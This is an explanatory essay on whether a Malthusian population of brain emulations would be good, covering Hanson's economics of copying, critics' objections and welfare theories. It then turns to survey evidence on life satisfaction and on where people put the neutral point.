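# Whether a Malthusian population of emulations would be a good outcome

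## What are emulations, and what would a Malthusian population of them be?

A brain emulation is a working computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough that it behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one. Since the 1990s, a small number of economists and philosophers have asked what would happen if someone did, and if each additional copy cost no more than the computer it ran on. One answer is that people would keep making copies until an ordinary emulated worker earned only enough to pay for its hardware, electricity and cooling. Economists call a population in this state Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who argued in 1798 that the human population tends to grow to the limit of its food supply. Writers who accept the forecast disagree about whether this vast population of emulations would be glad to be alive.

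### How an emulation would work

The idea of an emulation comes from computing. Someone who wants to run an old program on a new computer can study the program and write a new one that does the same job, or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. With an emulator, they can move the program across without understanding it. The economist Robin Hanson drew this comparison in an interview with John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He has been working out the consequences of emulating brains in the same way since 1994.

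Making an emulation requires a scan, a set of cell models and a fast computer. The scan records the type, location and connections of the cells in one particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the present method, in which technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one. The cell models specify how each kind of unit takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. A unit might be a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), a whole cell or a cluster of cells. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that a good enough model must exist at some such level, because physics is local and brain states survive small disturbances, though he allowed that it might be hard to find. The computer connects the models in the pattern the scan recorded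 and runs them. Given real or virtual eyes, ears and a voice, the emulation should respond as the scanned person would have, even if nobody understands how the brain as a whole thinks.

Zanichelli, Schons and their co-authors call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may copy the writer's style convincingly, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

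Hanson called emulations "uploads" in 1994 and later "ems". A copy's original is the person or earlier emulation it was copied from, and a copy clan is all the emulations descended from one scanned human.

An emulation would be software, so it would differ from a biological person in three ways that matter here. The most important is that it could be copied. Copying the state of an emulated brain to other hardware would create a second mind with the same memories and skills, and the two minds' experiences would diverge from then on. The new mind would need no childhood or training. An emulation could also make a short-term copy for one task or one day, after which the copy would end or retire to a much slower speed. A stored copy could replace a mind lost in an accident, which Hanson thought would bring near-immortality to those who could afford it.

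The remaining difference is speed. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson considered an emulation that runs about 260 times faster than a human and whose natural body would be about 7 millimetres tall. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) took a thousand times human speed as typical and estimated that running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of experience therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, though a faster emulation gets through it sooner.

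None of this settles whether an emulation would feel anything. In 1994 Hanson conceded that some people would doubt it, but replied that the model must act as if it felt, so many others would believe it did. His reply predicts what people would believe but doesn't resolve the doubt. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, complained on Econlib that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind, and builds all of *The Age of Em* on the assumption that emulations are as human as anyone else. The complaint is fair, but anyone who asks whether the emulations' lives are good has to make the same assumption, since on most views a machine without experience has no life that could go well or badly.

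There is some expert support for the view that emulations could be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and philosophers, whose median estimate was a 90 per cent probability that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. The respondents rated brain simulations the most likely kind to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took such minds seriously. People debating a Malthusian population assume that emulations would be conscious and would feel much as their originals would in the same situation.

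### Malthus on numbers and wages

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus argued that a population with plentiful food doubles every 25 years, as that of the United States had done, while the food supply grows by at most a constant amount in each such period. He took Britain as his example, with seven million people and food for seven million. After 25 years, there would be 14 million people and food for 14 million. After 50 years, there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after a century, 112 million people and food for 35 million.

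The larger numbers never come about because people cannot live without food. Malthus explained how this check works. Suppose a country can feed its inhabitants comfortably and its population then grows. The same food must now feed more people. There are more labourers than the work requires, so wages fall while food prices rise, and labourers must work harder to earn what they earned before. Couples put off marriage and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers and cultivate new land until the food supply catches up. Life then becomes tolerable again and the population resumes its growth. An improvement in farming therefore ends up supporting more people at about the old standard of living.

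English records bear much of this out. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared real wages with population from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved the population, and wages rose substantially. By 1600 numbers had recovered and wages had fallen again, and in 1630 both stood almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The simplest version of their model puts the real wage at

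W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity, Z the amount of land, L the number of workers and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters to output. Land is fixed, so more workers mean a lower wage unless productivity rises, and they estimate that English productivity did not rise at all before 1600. Something like this is the usual explanation of why most people before industry lived close to subsistence. Productivity grew slowly or not at all, and births absorbed what gains there were.

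The same estimates show that the pull toward subsistence was weak. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and England needed more than a century to make up half of its losses from a plague. Wages could stay well above subsistence for generations because humans reproduce slowly. If Hanson is right, emulations could multiply as fast as factories made hardware for them, as long as someone paid for it, so there is much less reason to expect their wages to stay above subsistence for centuries.

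Economic subsistence, for a human or an emulation, is an income that just covers the cost of staying alive and productive. Peasants spent most of it on food, while emulations would spend most of it on hardware, energy and cooling. A Malthusian population of emulations is one that has grown until the typical income is at or near that level.

### The scenario and its main texts

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* already contained most of the economics: cheap copying, a population explosion, falling wages and rising total wealth. Hanson recommended accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay or segregate them. In his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that competition among minds that can copy and alter themselves might favor those that had shed the things that make life worthwhile, possibly including consciousness.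 He returned to the Malthusian case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked, among other things, whether maximally efficient work would be any fun.

*The Age of Em* followed in 2016, and a revised edition in 2018 added four sections and nearly a fifth more text. It is the most detailed account, with topics ranging from cooling pipes to marriage, and nearly all of it is description. Hanson evaluates the world he has described only towards the end, where he finds that it does well by the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

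An emulation in that world might start the working day rested, in a virtual office, with a handsome body that never feels hunger, illness or dirt. Its colleagues are probably a team that was copied together, and all of them descend from a few hundred or a thousand exceptionally productive humans. They work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. At a thousand times human speed, those 12 hours take about 43 seconds of ordinary time. Short-term copies do most of the work, and many of them spend an hour on a single task. The typical worker therefore remembers a whole life but came into existence that morning and will end or retire before the working day is over. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each day a thousand copies split off, each did a two-hour job, and one of them went on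 to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, but the plumber and the copies together spent about 99 per cent of their hours working.

### How far off emulation is, and whether that matters

Human emulation is still far off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and report that no method can yet record every spike from nearly all neurons at once in any animal. Mapping has advanced faster, with the cost of reconstructing one neuron falling from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

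The most advanced work on emulation so far is on the fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems connected a model of some 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked to food, groomed itself and ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) lists the model's limitations: the neurons are simplified, learning and hormonal changes are largely absent, and the team chose by hand how nerve signals turn into movement. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete wiring diagram of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It calls modelling the human brain, which has about half a million times as many neurons, "out of reach".

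This is awkward for Hanson, whose scenario needs emulations to come before human-level artificial intelligence. In his 1994 essay, he supposes that designing a mind from scratch is one of the hardest tasks engineers will ever face, so human labour is still scarce and valuable when emulation arrives. In his 2016 book, he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability by then. Part of his evidence was an informal poll of researchers with at least 20 years in the field, who typically said that their field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human level in the previous 20 years. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries.

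As of late 2026, the expectation that emulations will arrive before human-level AI looks wrong. Machine-learning systems already do much skilled intellectual work, while the best-known attempt at emulation is an incomplete emulation of a fly. Caviola and Saad surveyed experts in early 2025, and 89 per cent thought it unlikely that any conscious computer would arrive before AI that matches people at almost all economically valuable tasks. If such AI is cheaper than emulated people, employers may never want emulations, and a Malthusian population of them may never form.

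We can judge whether a described world would be good without believing that it will happen, just as readers can judge the society in *Brave New World* without thinking Huxley a sound forecaster. The judgment depends on what the lives in that world are like, and how good or bad they are taken together. The odds do affect how much attention the question deserves, but Hanson told Horgan that even a one per cent chance of happening makes a scenario worth a book. The details of the description matter much more than the odds. If emulations worked four hours a day, or hated their jobs, the verdict might be different.

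### Predicting an outcome and judging it

In his talk, Hanson says he is describing what would probably happen if people did the least to avoid it, and that his listeners do not have to like it. His main tool, supply and demand, rests on the assumption that no one is in charge, in which case things can happen that nobody wants. So someone can fully accept his prediction that wages would fall to subsistence and still think the result would be a disaster.

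Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, which is not the same as what the life earns or how useful it is to an employer. Philosophers commonly picture welfare on a scale with a zero point, the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A life above that level is worth living, and a life only just above it is barely worth living. In 1994, Hanson defined "worth living" slightly differently, as "better to have existed than not". Many philosophers are wary of that comparison, because someone who never exists has no welfare to compare. Using the neutral level avoids this problem, because it only requires judging whether the life, taken by itself, is good for the one who has it.

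Subsistence is easy to confuse with the neutral level, but they measure different things. Subsistence is an amount of money, which for an emulation depends on the price of chips and electricity. The neutral level is the quality of life above which a life is worth living. A peasant on a subsistence income may have had a life well worth living, while a rich man in constant agony may not. People disagree about where the neutral level lies and how to weigh the number of lives against how well each one goes. These disagreements matter because the population could be enormous. Hanson thought that billions of fast emulations could live and work in a single high-rise building, so a small mistake about whether their lives are worth living would be a very large mistake about how good the overall outcome is.

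## Why would wages fall to subsistence?

An emulated population can grow without anyone wanting children, unlike the population Malthus described, which grew because couples had them. It will grow if a job pays more than the worker costs to run, someone will let a copy of themselves do it, and someone else will lend the money for the hardware. In his 1994 essay, Hanson shows how these conditions would bring wages down, using the example of a contract lawyer who is already an emulation.

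### The contract lawyer

Someone offers to pay for a copy of the lawyer. Hanson first assumes, for simplicity, that she doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. He thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, though whether her agreement justifies the copying is a separate question. The copy could practise law from its first day, so she mainly needs to know whether a lawyer's wages would pay for some minimum standard of living.

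If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan out of its wages, so nobody has to give it money. Hanson then supposes that the lawyer might enjoy her copies' company but wouldn't enjoy competing with them for work. However she weighs these, there is some threshold of expected income above which she will agree to a copy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulation's brain and body cost $25,000 and wear out after five years. Repaying the loan for them costs $6,000 a year, and energy and cooling cost another $6,000, so a copy needs $12,000 a year to survive. All 1,000 contract lawyers are emulations, and each earns $100,000 a year. Their clients spend a total of $100 million a year on contracts, however many lawyers share the work. Most of the lawyers would refuse to make a copy that earned less than $40,000, but two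 of them, Ruth and Tom, would make one that earned $15,000.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Left after running costs | Who still makes copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $88,000 | All of them |
| 2,500 | $40,000 | $28,000 | Ruth and Tom |
| 6,667 | $15,000 | $3,000 | Nobody |

At a wage of $100,000, copies are a safe investment and lenders are glad to fund them. As the number of lawyers grows, the same $100 million is split among more people. Most lawyers stop copying themselves when the wage falls to $40,000, but Ruth and Tom continue until it reaches $15,000. By then there are more than six times as many contract lawyers as before, nearly all of them copies of Ruth or Tom, and the lawyers who held out for more have lost their work.

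Ruth has a reason to stop making copies sooner, because each new copy lowers the wages of the copies she already has. If nobody else would work for less than $40,000, she could stop when wages reached $39,000 and keep her clan comfortable. With Tom in the market, she gains nothing by holding back, because his copies will take the jobs that hers don't. A few willing originals are therefore enough for Hanson's argument, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high.

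The same thing can happen in a trade that no emulation has learned yet. If the wage would cover the cost of training as well as the hardware, a lender can fund a copy to learn the trade, and then make more copies of the trained worker. Hanson described the resulting wage to Gizmodo as the sum of three costs:

wage = H + T / N + C

Here H is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of trained copies, and C is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of work. If training a lawyer cost $2 million, spreading that over 5,000 copies would bring it to only $400 per copy.

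Talent would earn very little extra, because a brilliant emulation costs no more to copy than a dull one. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson suggests that employers who now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wages would take longer to fall because early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, and a large clan that thinks alike might do badly in creative work. None of these obstacles would stop wages from falling in a trade like contract law, where Hanson thinks clients might prefer thousands of identical workers with a single reputation.

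### Where the fall would stop

Hanson considers two points at which wages might stop falling. Wages reach the limit of values when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going rate. They reach the limit of subsistence when living on any less would make workers so much less productive that they couldn't earn even that smaller amount. In the example, the limit of values is $15,000, and the limit of subsistence is $12,000 plus whatever else a lawyer has to spend to stay good at the job.

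Hanson agrees that wages would stop falling at the limit set by people's values if those values stayed as they are. Few people who would make productive emulations today would work for subsistence wages. But if two more lawyers would accept $13,000, their copies would take over the trade just as Ruth's and Tom's did. Each fall in wages leaves more of the work to people who value life even when it is hard, though they would not necessarily be happy.

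Selection of this kind also acts on humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century, as the sort of minority that could eventually dominate a population. But human generations take decades, and children often reject their parents' values, whereas a copied emulation starts work as an adult with exactly its original's values. Lenders would speed up selection further because they want their money back and would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. Once the most extreme originals had filled the labour market, values could change only as fast as people's attitudes shift with age or adapt to hard circumstances.

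This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, because it assumes so little about human nature. Wages would fall to subsistence even if most people refused to work for that little, as long as a few very able people in each trade agreed to.

However, Hanson doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. Wealth buys copies, so he expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their money. A lineage that is reluctant to copy itself ends up with a small share of the world's wealth and population. One that makes too many copies, because it likes having them, grows quickly but later falls behind, since many of those copies don't pay for themselves. The winners would cut what Hanson calls "frills", meaning spending that doesn't contribute its share to long-run productivity.

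So Ruth's clan would pay for a holiday if rested lawyers brought in enough extra business to cover it, but not if the holiday was merely pleasant. Hanson counts leisure as an investment, like new skills. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that even the hardest-working emulations take breaks, because people who never rest get less done. Children would mostly be a luxury, since raising one takes years and the fresh perspective a child might bring is cheaper to get from another adult. Selection would also favour emulations that are willing to gamble with a copy's existence, for example when the copy has a small chance of making a fortune and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Hanson expects the future to belong to people who regard that loss as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

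### What a subsistence wage would buy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to emulated minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. An emulated lawyer who costs $12,000 a year to run could then earn up to $48,000, much more than Ruth's copies earned.

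Some of that margin would pay for rest. An emulation that works 12 hours of each subjective day still needs hardware for the other 12, so it has to earn at least twice its hourly running costs for every hour it works. A short-term copy that starts rested and ends before it needs sleep has no rest to pay for. Hanson estimates that using short-term copies cuts labour costs by a factor of two or three, though the employer loses whatever the copy would have learned from the task. This saving helps explain why he expects short-term copies to do most of the work.

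Poverty of this kind could be physically comfortable. A poor emulation need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime, exhaustion, pain or sudden unexpected death, as Hanson points out in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Automation would take over the dullest tasks, so most jobs would be at least modestly challenging. Being poor would carry little shame, because almost everyone would be poor. Workers who could no longer compete might retire comfortably for as long as they liked, because running an emulation slowly is cheap.

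Comfort would be cheap because it would be virtual. Hanson describes emulations spending their leisure in spectacularly beautiful settings, though the physical city outside might look harsh, and its cooling water might be close to boiling as it flows out of the hardware. Virtual servants with minds of their own would usually be too expensive, since each would need something like a brain to run on. Free time would also be expensive, because an hour of leisure takes as much brain hardware as an hour of work and earns nothing, so a worker at subsistence could own a virtual palace but would have hardly any time to enjoy it.

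Caplan doubts that employers would let their workers be so comfortable. He asks on Econlib why creators wouldn't threaten emulations with pain and hunger to make them work harder, if emulations need not otherwise feel either. Hanson replied in a further Econlib exchange (2016) that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work, and that the few hundred most productive people alive today aren't motivated by fear of torture. Caplan answered that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not and still built him a bomb quickly. He added that employers would know exactly what to expect from a copy of a familiar worker, so they could set brutal quotas without having to punish most of the workforce.

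Caplan is right that Hanson's evidence comes from workers who can leave. The pleasant conditions in *The Age of Em* therefore depend on emulations having some legal control over their copies, or at least a right to end their lives, which Hanson thinks they would usually have. Hanson also argues that slavery would add little profit when free workers cost barely more than their hardware. That removes one reason for owning slaves, but it wouldn't protect a slave whose owner found that pain raised output.

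### Why growth would not rescue wages

Caplan writes on Econlib that the Malthusian model has been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but that it "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied like software. He already held this view by 2011, when he and Hanson agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but that humans would still live well because they would own land, capital and the machines. Caplan summarized his position on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that more people bring more knowledge, and so more wealth.

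Bill Woolsey, commenting on the exchange on Econlib (2016), thought the comparison with Malthus left out the motive for creating emulations. Human populations grew because people desire sex, and birth control has broken that connection. Emulations would not be a by-product of sex, so Woolsey asked why anyone would want so many. The contract lawyer example provides a motive, since each copy earns someone a profit until wages reach the minimum. Woolsey also asked what all these workers would produce. Hanson answered on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings.

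However, hardware multiplies only if its owners spend their profits on more hardware, and they could spend them on themselves. If most of them did, the population would grow more slowly, but the owners who kept reinvesting would hold a larger share of the hardware each year. The population explosion can therefore start with a minority of investors, much as the fall in wages can start with a minority of lawyers.

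Human wages rose above subsistence because economies grew faster than people could have babies, but emulations could multiply as fast as factories built their hardware. Hanson therefore expects the economy to double every month or so while wages stay near subsistence. Caplan finds this growth rate absurd. On Econlib, he cites zoning laws, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate.

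Caplan may well be right about growth, but slow growth wouldn't make the workers rich. Suppose factories could build only enough hardware to run a few thousand more emulations a year. Each worker would produce a lot and earn a high wage, but any number of stored emulations could use the same hardware, so its owners could raise the rent until it took the whole wage. Workers keep a surplus only when something about them is scarce, such as their training or their willingness to copy themselves.

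Two recent papers about artificial intelligence reach a similar result from another direction. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, rejects the idea that wages must fall to zero because software is free to copy. The copies still need chips and electricity, and those are limited. Where an AI system can do the same task as a person, Zhu derives a ceiling on the person's wage:

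W ≤ λ · k · r

Here λ is the number of hours of AI work that replace one hour of the person's work, k is the computing an hour of AI work uses, and r is the rental price of computing. Zhu's example is a junior paralegal who reviews contracts. If the AI is exactly as productive as the paralegal and uses one high-end chip, which rents for $2 an hour at 2024 and 2025 prices, the paralegal can't earn more than $2 an hour for that work. If a small model can do the job with a twentieth of the computing, the ceiling is ten cents an hour.

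When an emulation competes with its own copies, one hour of a copy's work replaces one hour of its own, so λ is 1 and k is whatever its brain uses. The ceiling on its wage is therefore exactly what it costs to run. Cheaper chips lower the wage ceiling for both the emulation and the human paralegal, but they also lower the emulation's cost of living, while the paralegal's food and rent don't get cheaper.

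Zhu lists several conditions under which the ceiling would shift or fail. A monopoly could push the price of computing above its competitive level, and employers might pay extra for trust, legal accountability or physical presence. A monopoly wouldn't help emulations, since they would have to pay the higher price themselves. A premium for trust might help them, but every copy in a clan would share it, and it would last only until another clan earned the same reputation.

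Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the long run, when AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Wages settle at or below the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Yet human workers as a group earn more than they did before AI, because a group of them could always form a separate economy and produce things in the old way. The wider economy therefore has to pay them at least as much as they would make on their own. This result holds if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the separate economy has to compete for it and the guarantee fails.

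This is compatible with Hanson's prediction that wages will fall, because emulations, unlike the humans in Restrepo's model, would have to pay for the computing they run on. An emulation in that economy would earn at most the value of the computing it replaced. Its earnings would just cover its own computing costs if its brain were the cheapest way of doing the job, and would fall short if other AI could do the same work with less computing.

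Wages might stay above subsistence if some essential physical task is never automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, shows that labour can then keep a fixed share of income. This would protect human workers, but not emulations that could control robot bodies, because copies could crowd into the physical work too.

### Could clans or governments limit copying?

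*The Age of Em* assumes that enough emulations will copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they won't organise to avoid competing with each other. Hanson had already said in 1994 that some clans might break the second assumption by deciding centrally how many copies to make and charging more than a copy costs to run, as software companies do.

How far a clan's wages can exceed subsistence depends on how good its rivals are. In a draft for the paperback edition, *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates that the best of 10 billion humans at a given task would be just over 3 per cent more productive than the second best, and 5 per cent more productive than the third. Even under the fiercest competition between clans, this lead would let the top clan give each worker 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. If the top two clans colluded against the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes and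 the second best 10. If the gaps between clans were instead like those between the world's richest people, each of whom has lately been about 10 per cent richer than the next, the top clan's lead would allow about an hour.

These gains are small, and they depend on the clan's members all keeping to a common wage. A copy that faces deletion for lack of work has a strong incentive to offer itself for slightly less. Hanson replies that clans which can't enforce a common wage won't recover what they spend on training and marketing, and will disappear. This explains why a clan would want to enforce the wage, but not how it could enforce it on a copy that already faces deletion.

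Governments might do better than clans. In a 2006 debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes proposed minimum wages, a cap of 50 working hours a week, and a rule reserving at least 30 per cent of each emulation's processing time for its own enrichment. Hanson replied with an example. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an emulation and the law sets the wage at $100. Hiring 10,000 employees legally would cost John Smith $1 million a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and none of them would be likely to report him. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson adds that the same gap between wages and costs would tempt criminals to steal copies of other people and torture them into working.

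To stop John Smith from copying himself, inspectors would have to check every computer capable of running an emulation efficiently, or know how many workers each product should require. The rules would have to apply everywhere, since a country without them could undercut the rest. Hanson and Hughes agree that this would require some form of global governance. Hughes is more hopeful about enforcement, because he expects the same advances in computing to make surveillance cheap.

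Hanson found it hard to imagine that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. He concluded that emulations would be very poor by today's standards whatever governments did, since ten times $1 a year is only $10. But that comparison uses human prices. If an emulation must work 12 hours a day to cover its costs, then at ten times the wage it could work 72 minutes and have the rest of the day free. At five times the wage, it would need to work less than two and a half hours.

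## Does living at subsistence mean having a life barely worth living?

An emulation at economic subsistence earns just enough to go on existing, but that doesn't mean its life is barely worth living. Subsistence describes its income, and the economics of copying doesn't determine how good or bad life is at that income.

### Income and welfare on one graph

In *For Shorter or Poorer*, the economists Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) plot welfare against yearly income, with zero welfare standing for being dead. Welfare rises with income, and they call the income at which it crosses zero the "welfare-neutral income". Anyone living on less than that has a life worse than neutral.

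Subsistence is another point on the graph's income axis. Below it a human starves and an emulation stops running, so the curve begins there. If the curve begins above zero, nobody who can afford to stay alive has a bad life merely because of poverty. If it begins below zero, some incomes are enough to keep a person alive but not to make their life good.

Take three emulated contract lawyers, again with invented numbers. Each costs $12,000 a year to run and earns exactly that.

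| Lawyer | Subsistence income | Income needed for a neutral life | Life at subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who enjoys contracts and likes her colleagues | $12,000 | Any income she can survive on | Above neutral |
| Tom, who is bored at work and content in the evenings | $12,000 | $12,000 | Neutral |
| Anna, who dreads every working day | $12,000 | $20,000, which would buy her shorter hours | Below neutral |

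A change in hardware prices can change the subsistence income without changing how anyone experiences their life. If emulated brains and bodies cost half as much, the lawyers could survive on $9,000, and competition would soon bring wages down towards that figure, but Ruth would still enjoy her work and Anna would still dread hers.

### What would make an emulation's life neutral?

Hanson's typical emulation is healthy and comfortable, but it works 12 hours a day, which leaves perhaps eight hours for sleep and four of free time. It sees its teammates often and probably has no children. Whether it belongs in Ruth's row of the table or Anna's depends partly on what welfare is, which philosophers disagree about.

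Hedonists think that welfare is happiness, or pleasure minus suffering. On this view, a life is neutral when its good and bad experiences balance, so it is worth continuing if the person would be happy on average (Dupret and Plant 2026, *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*). Suppose we score each waking hour from −10 to 10, and the emulation's four free hours score 5 each, for a total of 20. If its 12 working hours scored −1 each, the whole day would total 8, but if they scored −2 each, it would total −4. For hedonists, the emulation's lack of a family matters only if the emulation feels lonely or would have been happier with one.

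Short-term copies are less protected from having bad lives, because a copy that exists only to work has no leisure to make up for unpleasant work. If its work is even slightly unpleasant, a hedonist has to count its whole life as bad. Since short-term copies would do most of the work in Hanson's world, a hedonist's verdict on that world depends heavily on how work feels, and therefore on whether competition would favour workers who enjoy it.

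According to desire-based theories, a life goes well when people get what they want and badly when they don't. One way to find the neutral level is to weigh satisfied desires against frustrated ones, giving strong desires more weight. By this test, an emulation that wants above all to be an excellent lawyer could do very well working 12 hours a day. However, a copy inherits all of the original's desires, some of which it may be unable to satisfy. In Hanson's example of a copied contract lawyer, the original keeps her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would love someone who is married to the original.

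Some desire theorists count only what people want for their lives as a whole. On their view, a life is neutral if a well-informed person would be indifferent between having it and having no life. The copy could then miss its spouse badly and still have a life above neutral, because it would choose that life over none. This version nearly equates wanting to live with having a good life. That helps defenders of the emulations' world, but anyone who thinks people can want things that are bad for them will be suspicious of it.

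Dupret and Plant discuss a related theory, on which welfare is a person's overall satisfaction with life. If people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, they may also get to decide the level of satisfaction below which life isn't worth continuing. One emulation could then have a life worth living while another, living through identical days, does not.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and family life, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Skilled work would give the emulation knowledge and achievement, and its team might give it friends, but it would have little play and no children. If lacking a good is merely neutral, the emulation's life is worth living, however far it falls short of a full human life, because it has several goods and hardly any bads. But some people think that being unloved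 or unfree is bad in itself, as pain is. Enough of either could outweigh these goods, so even a cheerful emulation could have a life that was not worth living.

That last verdict is hard to accept about a worker with friends and an interesting job, but easier about a copy that exists for only an hour and spends it working alone on a contract.

### How satisfied are people with very little money?

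Nobody can survey emulations, so the nearest evidence comes from humans. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), cites two worldwide averages. People rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and most call themselves quite happy or very happy. When people are asked how often they have recently had various good and bad feelings, the average net score is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The second number is more useful to a hedonist, because zero on that scale is supposed to mean as much bad feeling as good.

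Those averages cover rich and poor people together, and Bostrom adds that people in richer countries report somewhat higher well-being. He thinks it is risky to extrapolate from either number to emulations, mainly because owners could directly adjust how their emulations feel.

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Most of the sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year, and only 64 per cent of the households had received any cash during the study period. The average across the sites was 6.8. Four sites averaged above 8, and the lowest averaged 5.1. For comparison, the World Wellbeing Movement (2026) puts the average Briton at 7.51.

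The sites came from a project on local knowledge of climate change, so nobody chose them for being happy. Their scores are surprisingly high. In the Gallup World Poll, which covers far more countries, no country with a yearly GDP below $4,500 per person averaged above 5.5 in the 2022 rankings. Part of the gap may come from the wording. Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, whereas Galbraith and colleagues asked how satisfied people were, which tends to produce higher answers. The difference was 0.3 to 0.6 points in older surveys and a full point in the latest comparison. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers had not shown with current global data that answers to the two questions are comparable. But subtracting a full point from the average of 6.8 would still leave it above Gallup's figure for every country that poor.

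Reported satisfaction varies among small-scale societies. In *Happy just because*, people in three Indigenous societies reported satisfaction only slightly above neutral, and those who were satisfied often gave no detailed reason. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported generally high satisfaction, and the most traditional Maasai group reported the highest.

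None of these communities is a clear example of economic subsistence. They live by farming, fishing, herding and foraging, so estimates of their cash income leave out much of what they consume. A family with $500 a year and good fishing nearby may be far from hunger.

The study is good evidence that people can be satisfied without money, but the more serious difficulty in applying it to emulations is that the satisfaction seems to come from things they would lack. Household wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction between individuals. When Galbraith and colleagues also allowed for which village a person lived in, they could explain 35 per cent, and individual wealth no longer added anything significant. They suspect that social support and trust matter most, and they cite research linking happiness to family ties among Inuit and to relations with nature and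 spirits among other Indigenous peoples. Many of these communities have plenty of kin but lack the excellent health and great comfort that Hanson's emulations would have. The emulations would have little time for anyone outside work.

### Where do people put the zero?

We can't tell from a score of 6.8 whether a life is worth living until we know which score is neutral. Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving well-being, collected eight survey estimates of the neutral score. The estimates average 2.82 out of 10 but range from 0.56 to 6.05. The table gives five of them.

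| What the researchers asked | Who answered | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| At what point is life worse than dying? | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| At what level of satisfaction would your life stop being worth living? | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| Which policies that save people from dying would you prefer? | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| Where would you be if you were as satisfied as dissatisfied? | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
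| What is the lowest acceptable level for living an extra year? | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

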